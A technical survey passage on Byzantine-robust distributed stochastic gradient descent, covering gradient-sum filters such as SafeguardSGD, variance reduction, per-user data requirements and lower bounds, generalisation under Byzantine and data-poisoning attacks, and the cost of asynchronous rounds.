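All honest users compute their gradients at the same parameters, so the sums of their gradients over the rounds differ only by accumulated noise. Suppose the noise in each gradient has length at most $V$. By an inequality of Pinelis, the noise accumulated over $T$ rounds then has length above $V\sqrt{2T\log(2/p)}$ with probability at most $p$, however many parameters the model has. Honest sums therefore spread out in proportion to $\sqrt T$, while the sum of a user with a constant bias moves away from them in proportion to $T$.

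The server has no access to the sum of the true gradients, so it uses one user's sum as a reference. It picks any user whose sum is within $4V\sqrt{TC}$ of more than half of all the sums, where $C = \log(16nT/p)$ and $p$ is now the accepted probability that the whole procedure fails. Since honest users are a majority, the chosen sum must be near an honest one. The server permanently excludes users whose sums are too far from the reference and continues with the gradients of the rest.

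With 25 users, 10,000 rounds and $p = 0.01$, the threshold $4V\sqrt{TC}$ is about $1{,}780V$. A user who shifts every gradient by $0.3V$ crosses it around round 6,000, but one who shifts gradients by up to about $0.18V$ on average can stay below it. Over a million rounds, the largest average shift that escapes the filter is only about $0.02V$. The filter does not need to catch every Byzantine user, because the damage an undetected user can do per round, on average, shrinks as training gets longer.

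One sum per user isn't quite enough for the convex proof. A Byzantine user could push one way while the parameters are on one side of the minimum and the other way once they have crossed it. Its pushes would cancel in the sum even though each of them did harm. The server therefore also tracks

$$A_t^{(i)} = \sum_{s=1}^{t}\langle g_s^{(i)},\, \theta_s - \theta_1\rangle.$$

The harm depends on the products of the user's errors with $\theta_s - \theta^*$, where $\theta^*$ is the unknown minimiser. This difference equals $(\theta_s - \theta_1) + (\theta_1 - \theta^*)$. The sums $A$ control the products with the first part, and the sums $B$ control those with the second part, which is the same in every round. A further check removes any user whose latest gradient is more than $4V$ from a reference gradient in the same round.

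The filter works for any $f < n/2$. With high probability, and leaving out logarithms, the loss of the averaged parameters exceeds the minimum by at most an amount of order

$$\frac{LD^2}{T} + \frac{DV}{\sqrt T}\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac fn\Big),$$

where $D$ is a known bound on the distance from the starting point to the minimiser. Alistarh and colleagues also prove that the last two terms are the best possible up to logarithms.

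### Why the filters assume bounded noise

An honest user whom the server excludes by mistake never returns, so every honest user has to stay below the threshold in every round. When noise is bounded, very large sums are exponentially rare, and covering all $nT$ cases adds only the logarithm in $C$. If the server knew only that the variance is at most $\sigma^2$, an honest user's summed noise could reach $10\sigma\sqrt T$ at some point with probability up to 1%. With 20 honest users, a filter with that threshold might exclude at least one of them in up to a fifth of training runs. A higher threshold would make this less likely but let Byzantine users deviate further without being excluded.

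Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, also assume bounded noise, but mention that a weaker condition is enough, in which the probability of noise longer than $s$ is at most $2\exp(-s^2/2V^2)$. This condition allows normal noise and adds only logarithmic factors. It still excludes heavy-tailed noise, such as the distribution with density $3/x^4$ for which the median gave the wrong answer.

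### SafeguardSGD

*SafeguardSGD*, by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, extends the filter to non-convex losses, again for any $f < n/2$. The server adds up each user's gradients over a window of rounds, excludes users whose sums are far from a reference, and averages the remaining users' gradients. It needs only the sums $B$ to find a stationary point.

This is surprising, because the harm in a non-convex problem comes from $\sum_t \langle \nabla Q(\theta_t), e_t\rangle$, where $e_t$ is the error that Byzantine users add to the server's step in round $t$. The server can't check this quantity because it doesn't know the true gradient. The proof gets around the problem by considering windows of about $1/\gamma$ rounds, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. If the curvature of the loss changes smoothly, then within a window the gradient changes roughly in proportion to how far the parameters have moved.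 Part of that movement comes from the earlier errors themselves. In the simplest case, where the curvature is 1 in every direction, the harm contains the products of each error with the sum of those before it, and

$$\sum_t \Big\langle \sum_{s<t} e_s,\; e_t\Big\rangle = \frac12\Big(\Big\|\sum_t e_t\Big\|^2 - \sum_t\|e_t\|^2\Big).$$

The filter limits the first term on the right, and the bound $V$ limits the second. Byzantine users therefore gain little from timing their errors.

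To bring the expected squared gradient norm down to $\varepsilon$, momentum with an aggregation rule of constant $c$ needs on the order of $(1/n + cf/n)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. SafeguardSGD needs about $(1/n + f^2/n^2)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, to ensure with high probability that the squared gradient norm is below $\varepsilon$ in a constant fraction of rounds. Its Byzantine term, $f^2/n^2$, is smaller than the ordinary sampling term, $1/n$, when $f$ is below $\sqrt n$, which is 5 for 25 users.

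The better dependence on $f$ comes from the stronger noise assumption. When every honest gradient lies within $V$ of the truth, $f$ users who stay in that range can move the average by at most about $fV/n$, and squaring this gives the $f^2/n^2$ dependence. When only the variance is bounded, honest users may occasionally send very large values that the server can't distinguish from false ones. Karimireddy and colleagues show that a squared error of order $f/n$ is then unavoidable in a single aggregation. The two rates also use different measures of noise, and $V$ can be much larger than $\sigma$.

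### Getting away from saddle points

A stationary point can be a saddle point. For example, the loss

$$Q(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \tfrac12\theta_1^2 - \tfrac12\theta_2^2 + \tfrac14\theta_2^4$$

has zero gradient at the origin, but it falls in both directions along $\theta_2$ until it reaches its minima at $\theta_2 = \pm1$. Gradient descent that starts with $\theta_2 = 0$ ends up at the origin and stays there. A small displacement in $\theta_2$ would grow by a factor of about $1+\gamma$ per step. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a displacement of 0.001 reaches 0.1 after about 48 steps.

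Byzantine users can interfere with this escape, since small errors can cancel a small displacement. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes the problem and gives an algorithm, ByzantinePGD, that provably escapes saddle points. Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out that it relies on full gradients, which makes it less practical than SGD. They also aim for a stronger guarantee, a point with $\|\nabla Q\| \le \delta$ where the curvature is at least $-\sqrt\delta$ in every direction.

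SafeguardSGD adds a little normally distributed noise to every step to escape saddle points. The proof compares two runs that start at the same saddle point and receive the same noise, except that the component along the direction of steepest downward curvature has opposite signs in the two runs. The difference between the runs grows exponentially, and the filter keeps Byzantine users from cancelling it. With probability at least 0.98, one of the two runs moves well away from the saddle. Each run on its own behaves like an ordinary run, so an ordinary run escapes with probability at least 0.49.

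Escaping a saddle point takes longer than ordinary descent, about $1/(\gamma\sqrt\delta)$ rounds instead of $1/\gamma$. The server therefore keeps two sums per user, one for each window length, and excludes a user who fails either test. For $\delta = 0.01$, the longer window has about ten times as many rounds. With this guarantee, the bound on the number of rounds grows by a factor of $d$, the number of parameters, which could be a million or more for a neural network. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that the added noise is there for the theory and that ordinary gradient noise is usually enough in practice.

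### Practical weaknesses of the filter

In SafeguardSGD as published, a gradient that the server receives in round $t$ can exclude a user only from round $t+1$ onwards, so a Byzantine user can get one vector of any size into the model before being excluded. Karimireddy and colleagues let 4 of 10 users send random vectors with a standard deviation of $10^8$ in a single round, and training did not recover. An easy repair is to check the latest gradient before the update. The filter of Alistarh and colleagues does this, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues mention that the server could add such a check to SafeguardSGD.

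Choosing the thresholds is harder. Allen-Zhu and colleagues set them automatically in their experiments, but this required running the task on an honest user beforehand. A server that can do this already has some trusted information. Permanent exclusion also keeps out machines that have recovered from a temporary fault. The server can instead readmit everyone at the end of each long window, and the convergence theorem still holds. Users can then exchange identities between windows, but not within one.

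### Variance reduction

Karimireddy and colleagues also analyse a version of momentum that corrects for its lag, *momentum-based variance reduction*, in which each honest user sends

$$d_t^{(i)} = g_t^{(i)}(\theta_t) + \beta\big(d_{t-1}^{(i)} - g_t^{(i)}(\theta_{t-1})\big).$$

Here $g_t^{(i)}(\theta_{t-1})$ is the gradient on the *same* data points as $g_t^{(i)}(\theta_t)$, but at the previous parameters. The correction adjusts the old average for the latest change in the parameters. The squared gradient then falls like $T^{-2/3}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes about 2.8 times as many rounds instead of 4 times as many. But users must compute two gradients per data point, and the stochastic gradients, not only their average, must change smoothly with the parameters.

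When users hold finite datasets, they can remove sampling noise entirely by computing the gradient over all $m$ points. Doing so every round would be slow. Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, do it only now and then. In their algorithm, *Byz-VR-MARINA*, the server makes a random choice for all users in each round:

1. With probability $b/m$, every honest user sends the full gradient of its empirical loss at $\theta_t$.
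2. Otherwise, it draws $b$ data points, computes how their average gradient changed between $\theta_{t-1}$ and $\theta_t$, and adds this change to the server's previous output $R_{t-1}$.
3. The server applies a robust rule to the messages to get $R_t$, and takes a step along $-R_t$.

In the second case, all honest users start from the same $R_{t-1}$, so their messages differ only in the estimated change. The variance of this estimate is at most proportional to $\|\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}\|^2/b$, which goes to zero as the steps get shorter. There is then no noise left to mask Byzantine users' messages, and the proof needs no bound on $\sigma^2$. An average round requires about $3b$ gradient computations per user.

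When all honest users have the same empirical loss, the number of rounds needed for a squared gradient of $\varepsilon$ is of order

$$\frac1\varepsilon\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{c f m^2}{n b^3} + \frac{m}{n b^2}}\right),$$

where $c$ again measures the quality of the rule. The squared gradient falls like $1/T$, much faster than with momentum. For batches of about $m^{2/3}$ points, the dataset size no longer slows training in this bound. For $m = 6{,}000$, that is a batch of 330. The rule may tolerate any share below one half, and under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

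*Byzantine Resilient Non-Convex SVRG with Distributed Batch Gradient Computations* (2019) had already brought variance reduction to this field, building on an older method. Byrd-SAGA combined variance reduction with the geometric median, but its proof covers only strongly convex losses. Gorbunov and colleagues also let users compress their messages.

Gorbunov and colleagues' result for homogeneous data requires honest users to have the *same* empirical loss, as when every machine can read the whole corpus. Users who each draw $m$ points independently from one distribution have slightly different empirical losses. A second bound covers such differences, but it has an error floor of order $(m/b)\,c\,(f/n)\,\zeta^2$ for the squared gradient, where $\zeta^2$ measures how far the users' full gradients differ. For independent draws $\zeta^2$ is roughly $\sigma^2/m$, so the floor becomes $c\,(f/n)\,\sigma^2/b$.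 More data per user therefore doesn't lower this floor unless the batch size $b$ grows too. The true error may be smaller, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee an arbitrarily small gradient of the population loss.

### SparseFed proves something else

The survey by El-Mhamdi and colleagues also cites SparseFed in support of the homogeneous guarantee. *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) studies attackers who want a model to fail on a chosen sub-task, for example by classifying planes as birds. Each user clips its gradient to a maximum length, and the server combines the gradients, then changes only the $k$ parameters with the largest updates. Panda and colleagues also propose a framework for analysing how well defences resist poisoning, and use it to analyse their algorithm's robustness and convergence.

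With a fixed clipping length $K$, SparseFed can't guarantee an arbitrarily small gradient despite any Byzantine minority, which is a different goal from limiting the damage to a sub-task. Suppose the model has one parameter, and 20 honest users all report the exact gradient $g$. Five Byzantine users send $-K$, which is short enough to pass unclipped. The sum is $20g - 5K$, which is zero at $g = K/4$, so training stops there. Selecting the largest updates has no effect when there is only one parameter. SparseFed may still be a useful defence against targeted attacks, but it isn't evidence for the central guarantee.

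### Comparison with RESAM

RESAM remains the only method here that works for any honest majority while assuming only that the noise is fresh, independent and bounded in variance. SafeguardSGD depends less on the number of Byzantine users but needs light-tailed noise and a smoother loss. Byz-VR-MARINA is fastest when users share a finite dataset. The bounds in the table leave out constants, logarithms and the dependence on the loss function. They bound the squared gradient norm, except for the convex filter, where they bound the excess loss.

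| Method | Main condition on noise or data | Byzantine share | Bound after $T$ rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESAM | Variance at most $\sigma^2$ | Below 1/2 | $\sigma\sqrt{\big(\frac{1}{n-f} + \lambda^2(n-f)\big)/T}$ |
| Centered clipping with momentum | Variance at most $\sigma^2$, known to the server | At most 1/10 | $\sigma\sqrt{\big(\frac1n + \frac{cf}{n}\big)/T}$ |
| Convex filter (Alistarh and colleagues) | Noise never longer than $V$ | Below 1/2 | $\frac1T + V\sqrt{\big(\frac1n + \frac{f^2}{n^2}\big)/T}$ |
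| SafeguardSGD, stationary point | Noise bounded by $V$ or with normal-like tails | Below 1/2 | $V\sqrt{\big(\frac1n + \frac{f^2}{n^2}\big)/T}$ |
| SafeguardSGD, approximate local minimum | Same | Below 1/2 | $V\sqrt{d\,\big(\frac1n + \frac{f^2}{n^2}\big)/T}$ |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | Same finite dataset for all honest users | Below 1/2, if the rule allows it | $\frac1T\Big(1 + \sqrt{\frac{cfm^2}{nb^3} + \frac{m}{nb^2}}\Big)$ |

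## How much data each honest user needs

In the theorems for local momentum and SafeguardSGD, the algorithms reach a small gradient by running for many rounds, with fresh data in every round. The parameters $\theta_t$ depend on the data points users have already processed, so only a new point is certain to give an unbiased gradient of the population loss. If a theorem requires a million rounds, each honest user needs at least a million data points.

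Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that the analysis of Krum assumes unlimited, independent access to stochastic gradients and doesn't give the error for a fixed number of data points.

A user with $m$ points can meet this requirement by using each point once and then stopping. The RESAM bound then applies with $T = m$, so the squared gradient norm falls like $1/\sqrt m$, and halving the norm itself takes 16 times as much data. In practice, users go through their data many times. Each user is then estimating the gradient of its own empirical loss, and the theorems no longer apply to the population loss.

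### A fixed dataset brings back the error floor

Suppose every honest user sends the exact gradient over its $m$ points. At a fixed $\theta$, the error of this gradient relative to $\nabla Q(\theta)$ has mean zero and expected squared length at most $\sigma^2/m$. By the definition of $\kappa$, the expected squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is then at most $\kappa\sigma^2/m$. The descent argument that gave a floor of $\kappa\sigma^2$ for single gradients now gives a floor of order $\kappa\sigma^2/m$, plus a smaller term $\sigma^2/((n-f)m)$ for the error of the honest average.

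More rounds don't lower this floor. For the loss $\frac12(\theta - x)^2$ and data with mean $\mu$, user $i$'s empirical gradient is $\theta - \bar x_i$, where $\bar x_i$ is the average of its data points. The true gradient is $\theta - \mu$. The difference, $\mu - \bar x_i$, doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it is the same in every round and averaging over rounds can't reduce it.

Local momentum and variance reduction remove only the noise that comes from drawing among the $m$ points. At a fixed $\theta$, the variance of an honest user's momentum around the true gradient is about

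$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1m + \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\right).$$

With $\beta = 0.99$, the two terms are equal at $m = 199$. For a user with 50 points, raising $\beta$ to 0.999 lowers the variance from $0.025\sigma^2$ to about $0.021\sigma^2$, and no value of $\beta$ brings it below $0.02\sigma^2$.

In the running example, where 25 users report a single number with normal noise, all the biases shrink by a factor of $\sqrt m$. The median's bias with five liars, for instance, becomes $0.31\sigma/\sqrt m$. To get the bias below $0.01\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the noise of a single data point, each honest user needs roughly this many points:

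| Byzantine users out of 25 | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 72 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 8 | 3,800 | 5,200 |
| 11 | 14,600 | 16,100 |
| 12 | 27,800 | 27,800 |

These numbers are somewhat too low because they include only the bias. If users draw fresh data each round, the random part of the error mostly cancels over the rounds, but with a fixed dataset it stays the same from round to round, as the bias does. For the median with five liars, the random part has a standard deviation of about $0.27\sigma/\sqrt m$, nearly as large as the bias. Each user needs about 1,700 points to bring the typical combined size of the two below $0.01\sigma$.

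Adding users doesn't reduce the data each one needs if the Byzantine share stays the same. With the median and very many users, each user needs about 1,020 points when 20% of users are Byzantine and 15,400 when 44% are, slightly more than with 25 users. A network of 2,500 users holds a hundred times as much data as one of 25, but the extra data reduces only the random part of the error.

A guarantee based on $\kappa$ alone requires far more data. With the median's proven $\kappa$, each honest user needs about 71,000 data points to reach a floor of $0.01\sigma$ on the gradient norm when $f = 5$, and about 870,000 when $f = 11$.

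### Why the error has to be small at every parameter vector

The bound $\sigma^2/m$ holds for parameters chosen independently of the data, but from the second round on, $\theta_t$ depends on the data. Training moves towards parameters where the empirical gradients are small, and they may be small there partly by chance. A model with more parameters than data points can often fit every data point exactly, which makes the empirical gradient zero even if the population gradient is large. Byzantine users may also know the honest users' data and steer training towards parameters where those data are misleading.

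Proofs deal with this through a *uniform bound*, which limits the error at every $\theta$ in some region at once. It then doesn't matter how training arrived at $\theta_t$. The usual way to prove such a bound is a covering argument:

1. Cover the region, whose diameter is $D$, with small balls of radius $r$. In $d$ dimensions, $(1 + 2D/r)^d$ balls are enough.
2. Suppose the gradient noise has normal-like tails with standard deviation at most $s$ in any single direction. At the centre of one ball, the error of the empirical gradient in a given direction then exceeds $u$ with probability at most $e^{-mu^2/2s^2}$.
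3. For the error to be small at all centres at once, this probability must be smaller than one divided by the number of balls. This requires $mu^2/2s^2$ to be larger than $d\log(1 + 2D/r)$.
4. By smoothness, the error changes by at most $2Lr$ between the centre and any other point of the ball. The proof can make $r$ very small, because $r$ affects the result only through the logarithm.

The error is therefore at most about $s\sqrt{2d\log(1+2D/r)/m}$ in the whole region. (Covering all directions as well adds a term of order $s\sqrt{d/m}$.)

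Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data*, use this kind of argument to bound how far one user's empirical gradient can be from the average over all users. When the distributions are identical, the distance is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(md)}{m}}$$

for all users and all $\theta$ in a bounded region, with high probability. If the noise has normal-like tails, this holds for every $m$. If the tails are heavier but still exponential, it holds only once $m$ is at least of order $d\log(md)$.

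The distribution of the noise across directions determines how much of this dependence on $d$ comes from the uniform bound. If the noise is spread evenly over all directions, $\sigma^2 = ds^2$ and the error at a fixed $\theta$ is already about $s\sqrt{d/m}$, so the uniform bound adds only a logarithmic factor. If most of the noise is in a few directions, $\sigma$ is not much larger than $s$, and the uniform bound can exceed the error at a fixed $\theta$ by a factor of around $\sqrt{d}$.

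Data and Diggavi combine their result with a filter that detects directions in which the received gradients vary suspiciously much. If at most a quarter of the users are Byzantine and the honest ones send full gradients, the squared gradient of the *empirical* loss falls to a floor of order $d\log(md)/m$. The squared gradient of the population loss then falls to the same order, because every user's empirical gradient is uniformly close to $\nabla Q$. For a model with a million parameters, $d\log(md)/m$ falls below 1 only when each user has about 31 million data points. One proof shows that this much data is enough, but neural networks may need much less.

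### What the median and trimmed mean achieve with fixed datasets

Yin and colleagues prove bounds directly for the population loss. Each of their users holds $m$ points, drawn once before training, and sends the full gradient over them in every round. The server takes the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean and uses a learning rate of $1/L$. Writing $\alpha = f/n$ for the Byzantine share and leaving out logarithms, the dimension and constants, the errors are

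$$\text{median: } \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} + \frac1m, \qquad \text{trimmed mean: } \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}.$$

The first term is the bias that Byzantine users can cause, and the second is the ordinary sampling error from all $nm$ data points. These rates bound the distance to the minimiser for strongly convex losses (which curve upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola), the excess loss for other convex losses, and the gradient norm for non-convex losses.

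The median's extra term $1/m$ comes from its error on skewed distributions. Averaging over more points brings the distribution of each user's report closer to normal, so this error shrinks quickly. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the median is 0.31 below the mean. If each user reports an average of 100 points, the median of very many reports is about 0.0033 below the mean, while a single report has a standard deviation of 0.1. The theorem requires bounded skewness, which rules out the earlier example with density $3/x^4$.

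In the non-convex case, let $\Delta$ be the full error bound, including constants and the dimension. After $T = 2L(Q(\theta_1) - Q^*)/\Delta^2$ rounds, at least one of the parameter vectors satisfies

$$\|\nabla Q(\theta_t)\| \le \sqrt2\,\Delta$$

with high probability. The theorem doesn't identify the round, but the server can choose the one in which its own aggregated gradient was shortest. Since that gradient is within $\Delta$ of the true one at every $\theta$, this choice makes the guarantee worse only by a constant factor.

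The theorem for the median has a condition that limits its use. It requires

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ell}{n(1-\alpha)}} + 0.47\,\frac{S}{\sqrt m} < \frac12,$$

where $S$ bounds the skewness and $\ell$ is a logarithm that grows slowly with $nm$. The number of *users* must therefore be larger than the number of parameters. Even with one parameter, a Byzantine share of 20% and $\ell = 10$, the theorem needs about 140 users, and more data per user doesn't relax this requirement.

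The trimmed mean doesn't need this condition. Its theorem covers any Byzantine share below one half, with an error bound of order

$$\Delta = \frac{vd}{\frac12 - \alpha}\left(\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}\right)\sqrt{\ell},$$

provided that each coordinate of the gradient has exponential tails of scale $v$ over the region in which training takes place. For fixed $n$, $f$ and $v$, this goes to zero as $m$ grows. Any honest majority can thus reach any target for the population gradient with a finite dataset per user, even if the loss isn't convex.

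The factor of $d$ makes the bound impractical for large models. The required $m$ grows with the square of the error bound, and therefore with $d^2$, which is $10^{12}$ for a model with a million parameters. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the bound's dependence on $d$ may not be optimal. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the median's error can be $\sqrt d$ times the lower bound in the worst case, if one measures noise by its variance in a single direction. Users would then need $d$ times as many data points as the lower bound requires.

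For convex quadratic losses, training needs only one round of communication. Each user minimises its own empirical loss and sends the resulting parameters to the server, which takes their coordinate-wise median. Yin and colleagues prove the same rate for this scheme as for their iterative algorithm with the median. Its accuracy is still limited by $m$, because each user computes its parameters from its own data alone.

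### No algorithm can avoid the need for data

Yin and colleagues also show that the term $\alpha/\sqrt m$ is unavoidable. They prove this for estimating the mean of normally distributed data, a strongly convex problem, when each user is Byzantine with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others.

Let the loss be $\frac12(\theta-x)^2$, and suppose the data have mean either $-a$ or $+a$. An honest user's average is normally distributed around the true mean with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt m$. In each case, the Byzantine users pretend to have datasets whose averages lie where the density of honest averages would be higher in the other case. If $a$ is small enough, these fake averages can make up the whole difference between the two densities, and the server receives messages with the same distribution in both cases. Its output is then off by at least $a$ on average in one of them.

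The largest $a$ for which this works satisfies

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{a\sqrt m}{\sigma}\right) - 1 = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives $a = 0.32\sigma/\sqrt m$ for a share of 20% and $1.24\sigma/\sqrt m$ for 44%, exactly the median's biases with very many users. In this example, no algorithm can guarantee an average error below $0.01\sigma$ with fewer than about 1,020 or 15,400 points per user, respectively. Momentum and records of each user's history don't help, because a Byzantine user can pick a false dataset before training and then follow the protocol honestly.

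The gradient at $\hat\theta$ is $\hat\theta - \mu$, so the lower bound applies to the gradient norm too. It also applies to any algorithm guaranteed to work for all smooth losses, since this convex loss is smooth.

Alistarh and colleagues showed that their convex filter is near-optimal by proving a similar lower bound, for losses that need not be strongly convex. To bring the excess loss below a target $\delta$, each user must draw at least on the order of

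$$\frac{D^2V^2}{\delta^2}\left(\frac1n + \alpha^2\right)$$

samples, where $V$ measures the noise and $D$ the size of the parameter region. Their proof covers Byzantine shares below 10%, but a larger share can't make the problem easier, since the surplus Byzantine users could simply behave honestly.

Without Byzantine users, doubling the number of users halves the data that each one needs. When a share $\alpha$ of the users is Byzantine, this holds only until the number of users $n$ reaches about $1/\alpha^2$, which is 25 users if $\alpha$ is 20% and about 5 if it is 44%. Beyond that, the term $\alpha^2$ dominates, so adding users does little to reduce the data that each one needs.

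*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) restates the lower bound for the gradient norm of strongly convex losses as $\sigma^2(\alpha^2 + 1/n)/\delta^2$. This matches the rate of Yin and colleagues except in its dependence on the dimension $d$. The lower bounds differ in $d$ mainly because Yin and colleagues give every coordinate the same variance, so the total variance is proportional to $d$, while Alistarh and colleagues fix the total variance.

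The table collects these results, with $\delta$ as the target for the quantity in the third column. It omits constants in every row and logarithms in all but the last.

| Result | Loss | Quantity below $\delta$ | Points per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean (Yin and colleagues) | Smooth, non-convex | Population gradient norm | $\frac{v^2d^2}{(1/2-\alpha)^2}\big(\alpha^2 + \frac1n\big)/\delta^2$ |
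| Lower bound (Yin and colleagues) | Strongly convex | Distance to the minimiser | $s^2\big(\alpha^2 + \frac dn\big)/\delta^2$ |
| Filter (Alistarh and colleagues) | Convex | Excess population loss | $D^2V^2\big(\alpha^2 + \frac1n\big)/\delta^2 + LD^2/\delta$ |
| Lower bound (Alistarh and colleagues) | Convex | Excess population loss | $D^2V^2\big(\alpha^2+\frac1n\big)/\delta^2$ |
| Outlier filter (Data and Diggavi) | Smooth, non-convex | Empirical gradient norm | $d\log(md)/\delta^2$ |

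### What "enough data" means

The survey by El-Mhamdi and colleagues states that the gradient can be made arbitrarily small if local datasets are sufficiently large. For any fixed target $\delta > 0$, a finite local dataset size $m$ is enough, but the required $m$ grows without bound as $\delta$ approaches zero.

With fixed datasets, $m$ has to grow in proportion to $1/\delta^2$, up to logarithmic factors. In the running example with five liars, lowering the target bias from $0.01\sigma$ to $0.001\sigma$ raises the requirement from 1,000 points per user to 100,000. If each point is used only once, $m$ has to grow like $1/\delta^4$, but this bound depends on the number of parameters only through $\sigma$ and the aggregation rule. It can therefore be the better guarantee for a large model and a moderate target.

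This limit doesn't apply to an operator whose machines all draw from one corpus, because every random draw with replacement counts as a fresh sample. But the guarantee then covers only performance on that corpus, and a model that does well on it can still do badly on new data.

### From the training data to new data

According to *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026), earlier work on robust distributed learning has focused mainly on the optimisation error, which is the gap between the algorithm's empirical loss and the lowest possible empirical loss. The other part of the error is the generalisation error, which is the difference between population loss and empirical loss at the algorithm's output.

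Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization under Byzantine & Poisoning Attacks*, study how this second part depends on what the attackers can do. They compare Byzantine users with data-poisoning users, who hold false data but otherwise follow the protocol. They use *uniform stability*. An algorithm is stable to within $s$ if replacing one data point of one honest user changes the expected loss on any given point by at most $s$. The expected generalisation error is then also at most $s$.

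Suppose that the loss is convex and smooth and that every gradient has length at most $C$. After $T$ rounds of robust gradient descent or SGD with learning rate $\gamma$, the stability bound under Byzantine attacks is

$$2\gamma C^2T\left(\frac{1}{(n-f)m} + \sqrt\kappa\right).$$

The argument compares two training runs whose datasets differ in one point. That point changes the average of the honest gradients by at most $2C/((n-f)m)$. Byzantine users can also act differently in the two runs, and in each run they can move the server's output up to $\sqrt\kappa\,C$ from the honest average. The parameters of the two runs drift apart by at most $\gamma$ times the sum of these differences per round, and the loss changes by at most $C$ times the resulting distance.

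For data poisoning, Boudou and colleagues use the aggregation rule *smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging* (SMEA), which averages the group of $n-f$ gradients with the smallest variance along the group's most variable direction. The term $\sqrt\kappa$ then improves to $f/(n-f)$. A poisoned user computes its gradients from the same false dataset in both runs, so it can't react freely to the changed point. But the change can still replace up to $f$ of the gradients the server selects. Boudou and colleagues prove that the poisoning bound is tight up to a constant.

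With 15 users, the Byzantine term for SMEA is 0.58 if $f = 1$ and 15 if $f = 7$, compared with 0.07 and 0.88 for poisoning. The paper's abstract gives the Byzantine term as $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ up to a constant, and this expression is only about 2.6 for $f = 7$. SMEA's proven coefficient matches this rate only when the Byzantine share is well below one half.

Neither attack term shrinks with $m$, but this does not contradict the rates of Yin and colleagues. Boudou and colleagues allow honest users to have different distributions, and a uniform stability bound must hold for the worst possible datasets, so their proof has to assume that honest gradients differ by as much as the maximum gradient length $C$ permits. When honest users share a distribution, their full gradients differ by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithms, so Byzantine users can do less harm as $m$ grows.

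Boudou and colleagues trained with SMEA for five rounds on the problem from their lower-bound proof, with 15 users, of whom one to seven were attackers. Each honest user had a single data point. All but one of these points were fixed, and the remaining one took one of two values with equal probability, so Boudou and colleagues could calculate the generalisation error exactly. The Byzantine users imitated data poisoning in the first round and then kept pushing the parameters in the same direction, while staying close enough to the other gradients for SMEA to select them. This attack did clearly more damage than the optimal poisoning attack, and the difference grew with the number of attackers.

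The experiment shows that Byzantine users can harm generalisation more than poisoned data can, but only on a problem built for this purpose, where honest users have different distributions and $m = 1$. Boudou and colleagues note that earlier theory found similar statistical error rates for both threats when honest users share a distribution. The lower bound from the two bell curves is consistent with this finding, since its attackers need only false data.

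They also suggest using zero-knowledge proofs to reduce the stronger threat to the weaker one. With these proofs, a user can show that its messages follow from a dataset it committed to before training, without revealing the data. The server would still need a robust rule, because such proofs don't show that the data are genuine.

For non-convex losses, Boudou and colleagues prove only upper bounds, which apply to SGD with a learning rate of at most $c/(Lt)$ in round $t$ for some constant $c$. With $c = 1$ and as many rounds as data points per user, the bound under Byzantine attacks stays above a positive constant as $m$ grows. The bound for poisoned data with the trimmed mean falls at a rate of $1/\sqrt m$ if the share of poisoned users stays below one half by a fixed margin and the learning rate is somewhat smaller. There is no matching lower bound, so this difference may come from the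 proofs. The analysis also doesn't cover local momentum, the method that gives the guarantee for any honest majority.

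## Synchronous rounds, late messages and training without a trusted server

All the guarantees for an honest majority assume synchronous rounds, in which message delays have a known limit. A user whose vector misses the deadline must therefore be faulty. Without a known limit, the server can't distinguish a silent Byzantine user from an honest one with a slow connection.

### How much a deadline is worth

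Suppose that in some round $b$ Byzantine users send false vectors and the vectors of $k$ honest users are late. If the server leaves out the missing vectors, honest users have a majority among the rest only if

$$k + 2b < n.$$

In a synchronous network $k = 0$, which gives the usual condition $b < n/2$. In an asynchronous network, $f$ Byzantine users may never send anything, so the server has to continue after $n - f$ messages or it may wait forever. The $f$ missing users may all be honest and the $f$ Byzantine users may all have answered, so $k = b = f$ and the condition becomes $n > 3f$.

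With 25 users, the number of Byzantine users the server can tolerate falls from 12 to 8. If $f = 8$, the server continues after 17 messages, of which at least 9 are honest. If $f = 9$, it continues after 16 messages, of which as few as 7 may be honest.

A deadline that is too short causes a similar problem. The protocol of Blanchard and colleagues replaces a missing vector with zero, so each late honest user counts as one more Byzantine user. If 4 of 25 users are honest but late, the server can tolerate 8 Byzantine users, compared with 10 if it left the missing vectors out. With identical distributions, leaving out honest users only adds noise, because the others estimate the same gradient.

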